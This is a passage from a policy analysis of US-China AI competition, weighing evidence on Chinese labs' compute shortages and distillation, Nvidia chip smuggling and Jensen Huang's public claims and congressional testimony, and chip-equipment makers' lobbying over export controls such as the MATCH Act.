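Mythos was also the model Patel and Huang had argued over. In December UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's October model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. So a Chinese company reached that level, as Huang had expected, but four months after Anthropic, which is the sort of delay Patel thought worth having.

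### What Chinese laboratories say about their chips

DeepSeek's founder named compute as the company's main constraint in 2024, and McGuire reports that the company did so again in December 2025, in the technical paper for its V3.2 model. Patel told Huang that leaders of Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, had made the same complaint.

Such statements can hurt the speakers' companies, because admitting to a chip shortage gives customers and investors a reason to prefer an American rival. But apart from any effect on Washington, complaining about the shortage also excuses a disappointing model and makes a good one look more impressive. The complaints are therefore weak evidence on their own, but they match how Chinese companies spend their money.

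Huang didn't deny that Chinese laboratories were short of compute, and told Patel that researchers with limited compute "come up with extremely smart algorithms". This fits badly with his claim in the same conversation that China had plenty of chips.

### How a small gap and a large gap can coexist

A seven-to-one disadvantage in compute ought to produce a longer delay than four months. McGuire reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Suppose that Chinese and American laboratories use the same methods, devote the same share of their country's compute to their largest runs, and expand at this rate. The delay in years, t, is then the time it takes compute to grow sevenfold:

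4.2^t = 7

This gives a delay of about 16 months. Chinese laboratories have lagged by much less than that, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

The assumption about methods is the first one to question. A laboratory that comes second can often build an equivalent model with less compute, because it can read published research and avoid approaches that failed for others. If it needs only a quarter as much, the delay falls to about five months. Huang is right to emphasize algorithms here. He told Patel that better computer science can still bring tenfold gains, while progress in underlying chip technology brings about 25% a year.

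Distillation may explain part of the saving. A company sends another company's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' July 2026 interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire accused Moonshot of distilling American models. The White House and the leading American laboratories have made similar accusations. McGuire noted that Kimi K3 often called itself Claude when users asked. This suggests distillation but doesn't prove it, because text written by Claude is now common on the internet, and a model can pick up the habit from that text.

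Moonshot has replied that original changes to Kimi K3's design improved it, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. He argues that distillation can help a company catch up but not take the lead, and points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after American laboratories had strengthened their defences. This counts against the claim that Chinese models improve only through distillation. It doesn't show that Moonshot had stopped distilling, since the defences may have let some answers through, and those collected earlier remain useful. Even McGuire says that distillation can replace only part of the training process.

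Chinese labs also have access to more compute than exists in China. McGuire cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is true, the model shows how well Chinese researchers can do with American hardware but is little evidence of how they would do with Huawei's. Other labs rent American chips abroad or use smuggled ones, and estimates of Huawei's output don't include these chips.

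Finally, China can concentrate its compute. A single training run needs only a small part of the country's total, so a few laboratories can stay close to the Americans even if the country as a whole can't. The shortage should then mainly limit how many people can use the finished models and how many copies can run at once. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and has to run on specialised chips, almost all of them American by McGuire's account. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found that Moonshot charges the same for K3's successor as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol.

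### Why supporters of controls also say that China is close

In December 2025 McGuire argued that America had a commanding lead in AI chips and that export controls were working. In July 2026 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that China was staying six to eight months behind and "not falling further behind". These claims are consistent because the first is about chips and the second is about models. He argues that China keeps up only by using American chips and copying American models, and concludes that Washington should cut Chinese companies off from American computing power, including what they access from abroad.

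This position is hard to refute because its supporters can take a wide model gap as proof that the controls are working and a narrow one as proof that China is getting round them. Huang's argument has the same weakness, because he treats a narrow gap as proof that controls fail and a wide one as proof that sales are safe.

Some evidence counts against the stronger claims about how much compute matters. McGuire expected China's compute shortage to worsen and warned that large H200 sales would help its laboratories close the gap. But UK AISI found in July 2026 that China's lag in hacking ability had already narrowed, though few if any H200s had reached the country. Smuggled and rented chips may explain this, as may better algorithms, and the measured lags don't show how much each contributed.

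DeepSeek's next model, V5, could help show how much the large gap in chips between the US and China matters. The company reportedly plans to train it on Huawei's chips in 2027. If V5 uses only those chips, doesn't rely on American models and still arrives within a few months of its American equivalents, then the chip gap matters less than McGuire believes. If it falls a year or more behind, his explanation for the small gap between Chinese and American models will look much stronger, and Huang will find it harder to argue that China already has all the compute it needs.

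## The claims that chips were not diverted and would not serve China's military

In 2025, while Nvidia was pressing Washington to relax its chip controls, Huang said publicly that there was no evidence of anyone diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that Americans needn't worry about China's military using them. Whether controlled chips had reached China by then is a question of fact, while much of the argument over lock-in and Chinese progress depends on forecasts that nobody can check for years.

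### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

Huang gave the first assurance to Bloomberg News in Taipei on 17 May 2025, saying "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He argued that Nvidia's newest system weighed nearly two tons, so you would not be "putting that in your pocket or your backpack", and that buyers who wanted more of Nvidia's products would "monitor themselves very carefully".

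The assurance was useful to Nvidia at the time, because measures to prevent diversion look pointless if no chips are being diverted. Days earlier the Trump administration had decided to drop the AI Diffusion Rule, which was partly meant to prevent diversion, and Huang praised that decision in the same interview. That month, Senator Cotton introduced his bill to track exported chips.

Huang's point about weight is weak evidence against diversion. Smugglers can send heavy goods by freight with false papers. A company in a third country can also buy the machines in an ordinary sale and then ship them on, and their size makes little difference to that. Many restricted chips come in much smaller machines than the one he described, such as servers with eight H200s.

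Huang's claim that there was "no evidence" understated what was public even in May 2025. Droulers noted that Singapore was already investigating whether shipments of Nvidia's chips broke the US restrictions. In April, a House committee had published a report accusing DeepSeek of running on Nvidia chips that the rules barred from China. Neither proved diversion, so Huang could fairly have said only that it was unproven.

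### What came out afterwards

The later evidence ranges from guilty pleas to rough estimates.

| Made public | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Financial Times reports that at least $1 billion worth of advanced US chips reached China that year despite the controls | Press estimate |
| August 2025 | US prosecutors accuse two Chinese nationals of shipping Nvidia chips through freight companies in Malaysia | Charges |
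| November 2025 | US prosecutors accuse four men of sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand | Charges |
| December 2025 | The Justice Department announces that a Texas businessman and his company have admitted smuggling, in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s | Guilty pleas |
| March 2026 | US prosecutors accuse three men tied to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers | Charges |
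| June 2026 | Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's compute | Estimate |
| September 2026 | Researchers find restricted chips in Chinese purchasing records and Asian trade data | Documents and the researchers' interpretation of them |
| November 2026 | Loan filings list a Blackwell rack in a Shanghai data centre | Documents that Bloomberg reviewed |

The Texas case is the best established because the defendants admitted the crime in court. According to prosecutors, the scheme ran from October 2024 to May 2025, so the smuggling was under way in the months before Huang spoke. Nothing in the case suggests that he knew about it.

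The Super Micro charges involve far more money. Super Micro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and one of the three accused men helped found it, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). If a court convicts them, this case alone will exceed the Financial Times' estimate. But the prosecutors accused people connected with an Nvidia customer, not Nvidia itself.

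C4ADS (2026), an American research group that traces illicit trade, looked for restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, a method that others can check. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of the chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers were companies without proper credentials, and the chips were part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

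Those sums add up to $15.1 million, about 1.5% of the Financial Times' estimate. Much of the gap exists because C4ADS counted only chips that a document named explicitly, and smugglers have good reason to leave the name out. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume.

Smuggling of at least $15 million in chips refutes the claim that there is no evidence of diversion, but it doesn't show whether smuggling matters to Chinese AI. If Feith's estimate of a third is right, smuggling does matter. But he advocates tighter controls, and his figure is inferred, since nobody has counted the chips directly. The evidence that diversion happened, and was going on when Huang spoke, is therefore much stronger than the evidence of its scale.

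### China's military and American chips

In July 2025, the month Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales, Huang said on CNN that "we don't have to worry" about China's military using American chip technology. He reasoned that an army wouldn't build its systems on chips that a rival government could cut off at any time.

Huang's argument has some support, because Beijing later told Chinese companies to avoid the H20 on security grounds, and an army should be at least as cautious as an internet company. But his argument covers only chips that the military buys or depends on directly. A civilian laboratory can train a model on Nvidia's chips and publish its parameters, which the military can then download. Washington can't cut off a model that the military has already downloaded, so the risk that Huang expected to deter the Chinese army doesn't arise.

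The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), whose subject is competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made this argument about DeepSeek in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 28 January. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. He quoted an internal Nvidia report's boast that DeepSeek's V3 model needed only 2.788 million H800 hours for its full training, equivalent to 2,000 chips running nonstop for 58 days. Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation planning units had since reportedly begun using DeepSeek's models, and the armed forces were testing DeepSeek-based tools for command and intelligence work.

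The evidence for these claims varies in quality. Nvidia's own documents show that it helped DeepSeek. Moolenaar concluded that this help allowed DeepSeek to get near-frontier performance from weakened chips, but DeepSeek's engineers were skilled enough that they might have managed without it. The evidence of military use comes from Chinese procurement records and state media, as interpreted by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, and others.

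Moolenaar also conceded that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist when Nvidia worked with it, and that "nothing in the public record flagged it as a military contractor". Because he wants stricter enforcement, his concession in Nvidia's favor is more credible. But it excuses Nvidia's collaboration with DeepSeek more than it excuses Huang's later assurance. One of the letter's footnotes cites an article on reports that China's military was using DeepSeek for non-combat work, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another think tank, published in March 2025, almost four months before Huang went on CNN.

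There is also some evidence of direct purchases. C4ADS reports that most of the institutions that bought the 56 chips have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. These ties don't prove that the institutions used the chips for military work. The number of chips is also small. If they matched the H800, repeating V3's training on them would take more than five and a half years, but many military tasks, such as sorting drone images, take far less computing power.

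Huang was probably right that China's military doesn't want to depend on American chips. But his assurance that "we don't have to worry" went well beyond that, and published reports had already pointed to a way the chips could help the military without its owning any. The assurance therefore counts as downplaying. It is a milder case than the diversion claim because Huang was giving an opinion about risk and explained his reasoning, which listeners could judge for themselves.

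### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company whose former executive figured in Huang's resignation, rents out computing power. C4ADS puts its imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025, and cites press reports that it was the largest such importer in Southeast Asia. A Singapore company could import the chips lawfully, so that total doesn't measure smuggling. C4ADS was concerned mainly with Megaspeed's ownership, which involves a network of people who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed were a subsidiary of a company headquartered in China, sending it advanced chips would have required a licence, even in Singapore, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's reading of its rules. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

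The most damaging dates come from Huang's Senate testimony, as reported in NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed didn't want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

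When Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, he already knew that the US government suspected a major customer. Nvidia stopped selling to that customer within about six weeks.

An investigation doesn't prove smuggling, and Huang told House members that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites had found nothing to support the claims. But inspectors learn little about machines that the owner wants to hide. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed is better evidence of what Nvidia's staff thought, because it meant giving up a very large customer. Huang says he had no part in that decision. According to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026), he testified that he learned of the listing only afterwards and didn't know the reason for it.

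Nvidia kept its concerns private until December 2026, about 18 months after the listing, when Huang first spoke of them publicly. Few outsiders could have known that Nvidia had cut off one of its largest customers in the region, so most had no reason to think its silence was significant. During those months, Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act and the administration approved the H200.

### The resignation, the return and the Shanghai rack

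Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after news organisations reported his affair with the former executive Alice Huang. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, but Attorney General Todd Blanche said that month that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, according to Huamani and Madhani's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). The department was also conducting a criminal investigation involving Megaspeed and possible breaches of export controls. In its first statement on the affair, Megaspeed said it took its duty to comply with those controls "extremely seriously" (Associated Press, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026).

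Nvidia's board at first rejected Huang's offer to return, but voted unanimously to bring him back on 23 November, after Trump had called for his reinstatement. Trump took credit, telling CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do". He added that, according to the attorney general, the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Trump still wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

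Ten days later a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The statement carries some weight because the department can see files that outsiders can't. But the official works for an administration whose president had campaigned for Huang's return, and the investigation of Megaspeed was still open.

On 27 November Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Exporting Blackwells to China has always required a US licence. The evidence came from loan documents, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carried the report. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a Blackwell rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and the lender's filings gave the rack's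 serial number. The second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a Blackwell server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

The evidence for the first machine is stronger because it includes a serial number that others can check. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* that Bloomberg traced the number to the computer maker Gigabyte. The rack holds 72 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, more than C4ADS found in total in six months of Chinese purchasing records. It weighs more than 1,500 kilograms and stands two metres tall, and Huang had thought machines like this too big to smuggle.

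The documents don't show who brought the Blackwell system to Shanghai. The Brussels Times' *Nvidia chips found in Chinese datacenter linked to Alice Huang* (2026) noted that the route remained unclear, and a rack can change hands several times after it leaves the manufacturer. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The report is therefore strong evidence that the system reached China, but much weaker evidence that Megaspeed sent it.

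### Huang's answers to Congress

Huang spent nearly 12 hours with members of two House committees on 1 December and about three hours before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) observed that he was no longer confident that chips were not being smuggled. He told Senator Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled", and said they contained Nvidia's chips.

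He also took back the second reason for confidence he had given in 2025, that Nvidia's buyers monitored themselves carefully. He now told Senator Andy Kim that "the challenge of knowing your end users is a real problem", and told the House committees that the supply chain had "too many points of leakages". He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies, so Nvidia often has no dealings with the end users. But that was equally true in May 2025. If the supply chain keeps Nvidia from knowing where its chips end up, Huang had no good basis for telling the public that they weren't reaching China.

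The House committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the 253-page transcript. When they asked Huang about his communications with Trump and Lutnick, he said that he routinely deleted his messages but couldn't recall whether he had deleted those with the president.

Huang's congressional testimony can also help test how his claims changed when a knowing falsehood could be a crime. *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his prepared statement to the House said Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". Two days later, he wrote to the Senate, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." The House statement made a qualified claim about what Megaspeed had done, while the Senate letter described only what Huang had believed, which could be true even if Megaspeed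 had diverted chips.

His statement about Nvidia's customers is even harder to disprove. He wrote that it was his "belief" that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. To show that this was a lie, a prosecutor would have to prove what Huang believed about what Nvidia believed. The statement also does not rule out sales to customers that Nvidia only suspected of diverting chips.

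He became firmer about Alice Huang. He told the House that he didn't believe he had ever given her confidential information, then told the Senate, "I never provided sensitive or confidential information to her." This flat denial counts for more than the hedged ones because it is easier to disprove.

Lawyers advise honest witnesses to qualify their answers too, so the careful wording is no sign of guilt. Huang's admission that smuggling was happening also shows little about what he knew in 2025, because by late 2026 a denial would have been absurd. His disclosure to the Senate that he had known of the Megaspeed investigation since 2024 is more telling, because he hadn't mentioned it to the reporters who heard that there was no evidence of diversion.

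That week, Nvidia also told the securities regulator that it had found material weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting, and that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone", according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. The company had to delay its quarterly report, and the favourable audit of those controls no longer holds. The admission is credible because it was damaging to Nvidia and carried legal liability. It concerns accounting controls and doesn't show where any chip went, but it does make it harder to assume that worrying information about a customer would have reached Huang, or that he would have passed it on.

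### Innocent explanations

Huang told the senators, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). He might have meant well in any of three ways.

Huang may not have known. About 60 people report directly to him, and he may not have heard about one customer, or may have forgotten. This fits his testimony that he heard about the no-sell list only later. But he did know about the government's investigation, and if he lacked information, he should have said so instead of telling the public that there was nothing to find.

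Huang may instead have used "evidence" in a narrow sense, to mean proof that would stand up in court or that Nvidia's own inspectors had found. In that sense his statement was at least defensible in May 2025, because the Texas defendants didn't plead guilty until later that year and Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed had reportedly found nothing. He may also have been thinking only of the newest Blackwell systems, since he used one as his example. But he said "any AI chip diversion", then explained why diversion was impractical and why customers would prevent it. An ordinary listener would conclude that it wasn't happening. If Huang meant only that nobody had proved it, he left out the fact that would have corrected that mistake.

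Legal advice is a good explanation for why he failed to recall so much in December 2026. Almost any lawyer would tell a witness not to guess during a criminal investigation, and a man who runs a company of Nvidia's size will have forgotten a great deal. But legal advice can't explain the May 2025 statement, which a lawyer who warns clients against guessing is unlikely to have approved.

None of the three reconciles what Huang said about diversion with the evidence available to him. The discrepancy favoured Nvidia, so his claim meets the definition of distortion. This is a stronger case of distortion than his remarks about Huawei's chips, because it concerns Nvidia's own customers, and he could find out more about them than almost any outsider could.

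Hendrix reports Warren as saying that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" and to his investors, and "perhaps lied to government regulators". To prove a lie, she would need to show that he believed chips were reaching China when he said there was no evidence of it. The public record shows only that he had reason to suspect it. He may have persuaded himself that a good customer was innocent, and his personal tie to one of its executives may have made that easier.

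The charge that he misled officials is weaker. In March 2026 Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks asked Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks had influenced the decision to license chip sales to China. But the government was investigating Megaspeed before Huang made those remarks, so some officials knew more about possible diversion than he had told reporters. The Justice Department also announced the Texas case and publicised proof of smuggling on 8 December 2025, the same day that Trump said he would allow H200 sales. Huang's assurance was more likely to mislead people who couldn't see the investigators' files, including shareholders, journalists and most members of Congress who were deciding whether to make Nvidia track its chips.

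## Other firms and investors with money in China

Lam Research, an American company whose machines etch circuits into silicon, depends on China far more than Nvidia does. China accounted for $2.89 billion, or 35%, of Lam's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). Licensed chip sales in China recently made up about 2% of Nvidia's revenue.

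Companies earn money from China in different ways, so they gain from different beliefs. Share of revenue alone doesn't explain how much a company plays down the competition. If it did, Lam would do so more than Nvidia. Lam sells to Chinese chip factories, so it gains if Washington thinks that stopping those sales would achieve little. Apple and Tesla manufacture in China and need Beijing's goodwill, which gives them a reason to describe the rivalry as mild or to avoid the subject. An American company that builds its product on a free Chinese AI model gains if people think such models are good and safe.

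### How much equipment makers earn in China

Five companies make 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam and KLA in the United States. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, put their combined sales to China at $38 billion in 2024. That was 39% of their revenue, and 66% more than in 2022, the year the broad US export controls began. The committee obtained the figures from the companies and didn't accuse any of them of breaking the law.

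Dependence on China has fallen since then at the three companies with more recent figures:

| Company | China's share of revenue in 2024 | China's share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 36% | About 20% for the year |
| Applied Materials | 36% | 28% in the quarter to July |
| Lam Research | About 42% | 35% in the quarter to September |

Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) gives the 2024 shares for ASML and Applied, and a share of up to 44% for Tokyo Electron. Lam's share is derived from the committee's data. Applied's share fell partly because its American sales nearly doubled as a proportion of its total sales, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the three American makers still earned $19 billion from China in 2025.

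### What the industry told Washington

Trade bodies make a large part of the industry's case, so individual companies do not have to defend their Chinese sales in public. When the US government tightened its export controls in October 2023, SEMI (2023), which represents the chip supply chain worldwide, warned of "the risks of unilateral and broad controls". TechNet, a network of technology executives, asked Congress in April 2026 for targeted controls aligned with those of allies.

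In September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) told congressional leaders that the GAIN AI Act's requirements "would be impossible to comply with as a practical matter". Nvidia later complied with a similar requirement for the H200 and sold billions of dollars' worth. Complying with the bill would have been harder because it would have covered more products and countries, but "impossible" was too strong.

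In March 2026 SIA opposed the Chip Security Act's plan for locating exported chips, objecting to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA 2026). Nvidia's location tool shows that tracking a data centre's chips is feasible when the customer cooperates. Building a check that a smuggler can't defeat is harder, and SIA may still be right to doubt that it's feasible.

Both of SIA's claims exaggerated how hard a rule would be to follow, but neither played down China's abilities or intentions. An industry that wants looser rules can argue about cost and feasibility, on which it is the acknowledged expert, without mentioning the rivalry.

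### The MATCH Act

The equipment makers' biggest fight of 2026 was over the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The bill would give the US government 150 days to persuade allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they refused, Washington would impose the controls itself, on the grounds that the foreign machines contain American technology. The bill would also ban sales anywhere in China of the more capable deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuits. ASML dominates the market for these machines. China already cannot buy the company's more advanced extreme ultraviolet machines.

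Freifeld reports in *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales* that Tokyo Electron and all three American makers lobbied on the bill. The first draft, introduced on 2 April, alarmed the industry in the US and abroad. It would have banned sales to China of a type of etching machine that Lam and Tokyo Electron make. Two weeks later, according to Freifeld, the sponsor circulated a new draft that dropped that ban but kept the one on ASML's machines. The revision spared Lam, an American company, a loss and left the largest burden on ASML, a Dutch one. That fits the American makers' interests, but the record doesn't show whose lobbying produced the change.

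The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. By July senators had added it to a draft of the annual defence bill, together with the Chip Security Act and a bill to give Congress a say over chip sales, according to a news item reposted in Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026). 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Congress was still trying to pass it before the year-end recess in early December. Passage may now slip to next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

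### Did the sales go to foreign rivals?

The American makers mainly argue that controls imposed by one country alone hand business to foreign competitors. Lam told the US securities regulator in its latest quarterly filing that licensing rules had cut its Chinese revenue and exposed it more to foreign competition, but it named no competitor. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American companies may not service machines in China's advanced chip factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. Servicing can provide up to a quarter of an equipment maker's income.

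Supporters of tighter controls agree. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a Republican sponsor of the MATCH Act, says that allied companies are "backfilling U.S. tools", meaning they fill the orders American companies have to refuse. This agreement between sellers and hawks is weaker evidence than usual, because sellers can use the same fact to argue for looser American rules and hawks can use it to argue for stricter foreign ones.

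The House committee's data on sales to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time of the sale allow a more direct test. The three American makers sold those companies $786 million worth of goods and services in 2024, down 56%, or about $1 billion, from 2022. ASML and Tokyo Electron together sold them $4.2 billion worth, more than three times as much as in 2022 and an increase of at least $2.8 billion.

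These numbers look like a clear case of business moving abroad, but three things complicate them.

The restricted lists grew. For example, the US government added the memory chipmaker YMTC in December 2022. A Japanese company that sold YMTC the same amount every year would have appeared to increase its restricted sales sharply after that. Some of the apparent tripling must therefore come from existing customers being added to the lists.

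ASML accounted for $2.98 billion of the $4.2 billion foreign total. No American company makes its main product, lithography machines, so Lam and Applied don't lose a sale when a Chinese factory buys one. Tokyo Electron does compete directly with the American makers, and it sold restricted companies $1.23 billion worth of equipment in 2024. Its sales to them grew by at most that amount from 2022, which is only slightly more than the Americans lost. It could therefore have taken most of the Americans' lost business, but the data don't show that it did.

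Some of the business may also have moved to Lam's other Chinese customers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a restricted list fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all the companies that would be on a list by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that new Chinese factories, some tied to Huawei, bought what the older ones no longer could. Lam broke no rule the committee knew of, since it could sell to the new factories without a licence until the government listed them. The controls on particular companies therefore cost Lam much less than the fall in restricted sales suggests.

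The $1 billion the American makers lost was only about 2% of their worldwide revenue. Their claim that foreign rivals gain from one-sided controls is therefore probably true, and Tokyo Electron's sales are the best evidence for it. But the stronger claim, that such controls only shift sales between companies, is wrong. The committee found that China's capacity to make advanced processor chips had grown little since the controls began, while its output of simpler chips, which the controls mostly don't cover, kept rising.

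The government also weakened the controls by applying them leniently. Between 2021 and 2024, one equipment maker asked for 196 licences to supply SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and its restricted affiliates. Officials approved 110, refused 22, and either returned the rest or left them pending. A critic who says the controls on SMIC achieved little is partly describing controls that Washington often waived.

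### ASML's argument is different

ASML argues that a forced cut-off would speed up China's own equipment makers, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. Huang makes the same argument about chips and Huawei. ASML has no foreign rivals in advanced lithography, so it can't complain that they take its business.

According to 葉, JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that as much as $9 billion in sales is at risk.

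The House committee reports that Chinese equipment makers' share of the Chinese market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. But most of that growth was outside lithography, and much of it probably came before the October 2022 controls could have had an effect. China's ambition to make its own lithography machines also predates the controls. A 2015 government roadmap called for Chinese deep ultraviolet machines of the more advanced type by 2025. When the committee published its report in October 2025, Chinese companies had a prototype in testing but no commercially viable machine.

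Chinese factories responded to the first lithography controls mainly by buying more from ASML. After the Dutch government restricted three of ASML's better deep ultraviolet models in late 2023, Chinese orders for a less advanced model nearly tripled. In 2024 ASML sent China 70% of the machines it sold in that category. Chinese buyers may have been stockpiling against a future ban, so their orders don't show what they would do if ASML had to stop selling to China altogether.

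ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that ASML's argument fits other companies' products better than its own. Chinese machines for etching silicon and depositing thin layers on it are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, so a ban on Tokyo Electron or Lam could well help Chinese makers win customers. Those makers have little to offer in lithography. If ASML's machines in China stopped working, ChinaTalk writes, it might be "the death knell to Chinese advanced chipmaking for some years". The machines might keep running for a while, though, because ASML's service engineers in China are mostly Chinese and could go on repairing them for another employer, and Chinese suppliers could copy some of the parts.

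European governments have taken ASML's side. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a trade ministers' meeting on 30 November. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has a reason to emphasise disputes between the US and its allies, but it quotes the ministers by name and credits the story to Politico.

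At that meeting the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that Europe's controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". He may well be right if leakage means sales that break European law. But Washington, including the MATCH Act's sponsors, objects to ASML's $2.98 billion in sales to companies on US restricted lists. Those sales were legal in Europe, so his statement doesn't address that objection.

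### What executives told investors

The chief executives of two equipment makers sounded much calmer about losing China than the trade bodies did. Peter Wennink, who then ran ASML, said that if China were shut out of growth, customers would build the same factories elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup", and that the outlook for 2030 wouldn't change very much. Asked about the American controls of 2022, Rick Wallace of KLA said "it doesn't matter that much" to KLA where its customers invest. The House committee quotes both men to show that the industry doesn't need China.

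The remarks weakened the speakers' position in Washington, since they undercut any claim that controls would deprive American companies of research money. They also served to reassure shareholders. The two messages can both be true if controls hurt the companies for only a few years. But an official who hears only about the harm is missing part of what the companies believe.

Events since then support the calmer message. China accounted for a smaller share of revenue at both Applied and Lam in 2026 than in 2024, yet both companies reported record quarterly revenue because the AI boom has raised demand for their machines elsewhere.

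### AMD, Qualcomm, Apple and Tesla

AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, has argued a milder version of Nvidia's case. Like Nvidia, it designed a weaker chip for China, and it took a charge of about $800 million when the US government blocked that chip in April 2025. The next month its chief executive, Lisa Su, told a Senate committee that export controls had a place, but that American technology had to stay widely available abroad or other countries would adopt someone else's. AMD gains from any market Nvidia reopens, so it can leave most of the arguing, and most of the criticism, to Huang.

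Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, made the argument about foreign rivals years before the MATCH Act. In 2020 it lobbied for permission to sell to Huawei, saying that a ban would send billions of dollars in sales to Samsung and the Taiwanese company MediaTek. That August, the US government kept those rivals from taking the business by extending the ban to foreign chips made with American technology. The MATCH Act's supporters hope to do the same with equipment. Huawei's phone business shrank badly and recovered only after 2023, when it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. That recovery supports ASML's warning, since a customer that had been cut off did eventually find a Chinese supplier.

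Qualcomm has also worked through SIA. In July 2023 the chief executives of Qualcomm, Intel and Nvidia went to Washington to discuss China policy, and that week SIA asked the government to hold off on further restrictions.

Apple has mostly kept quiet about chip controls. China provided about a sixth of its sales in the mid-2020s and assembled most of its phones, so Apple had little to gain and a lot to lose by taking a public position on the rivalry. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, told an audience in Beijing in March 2023 that Apple and China had a "symbiotic" relationship, which was a reasonably accurate description of their business ties. Apple's silence about the rivalry isn't evidence that it thinks the competition is harmless.

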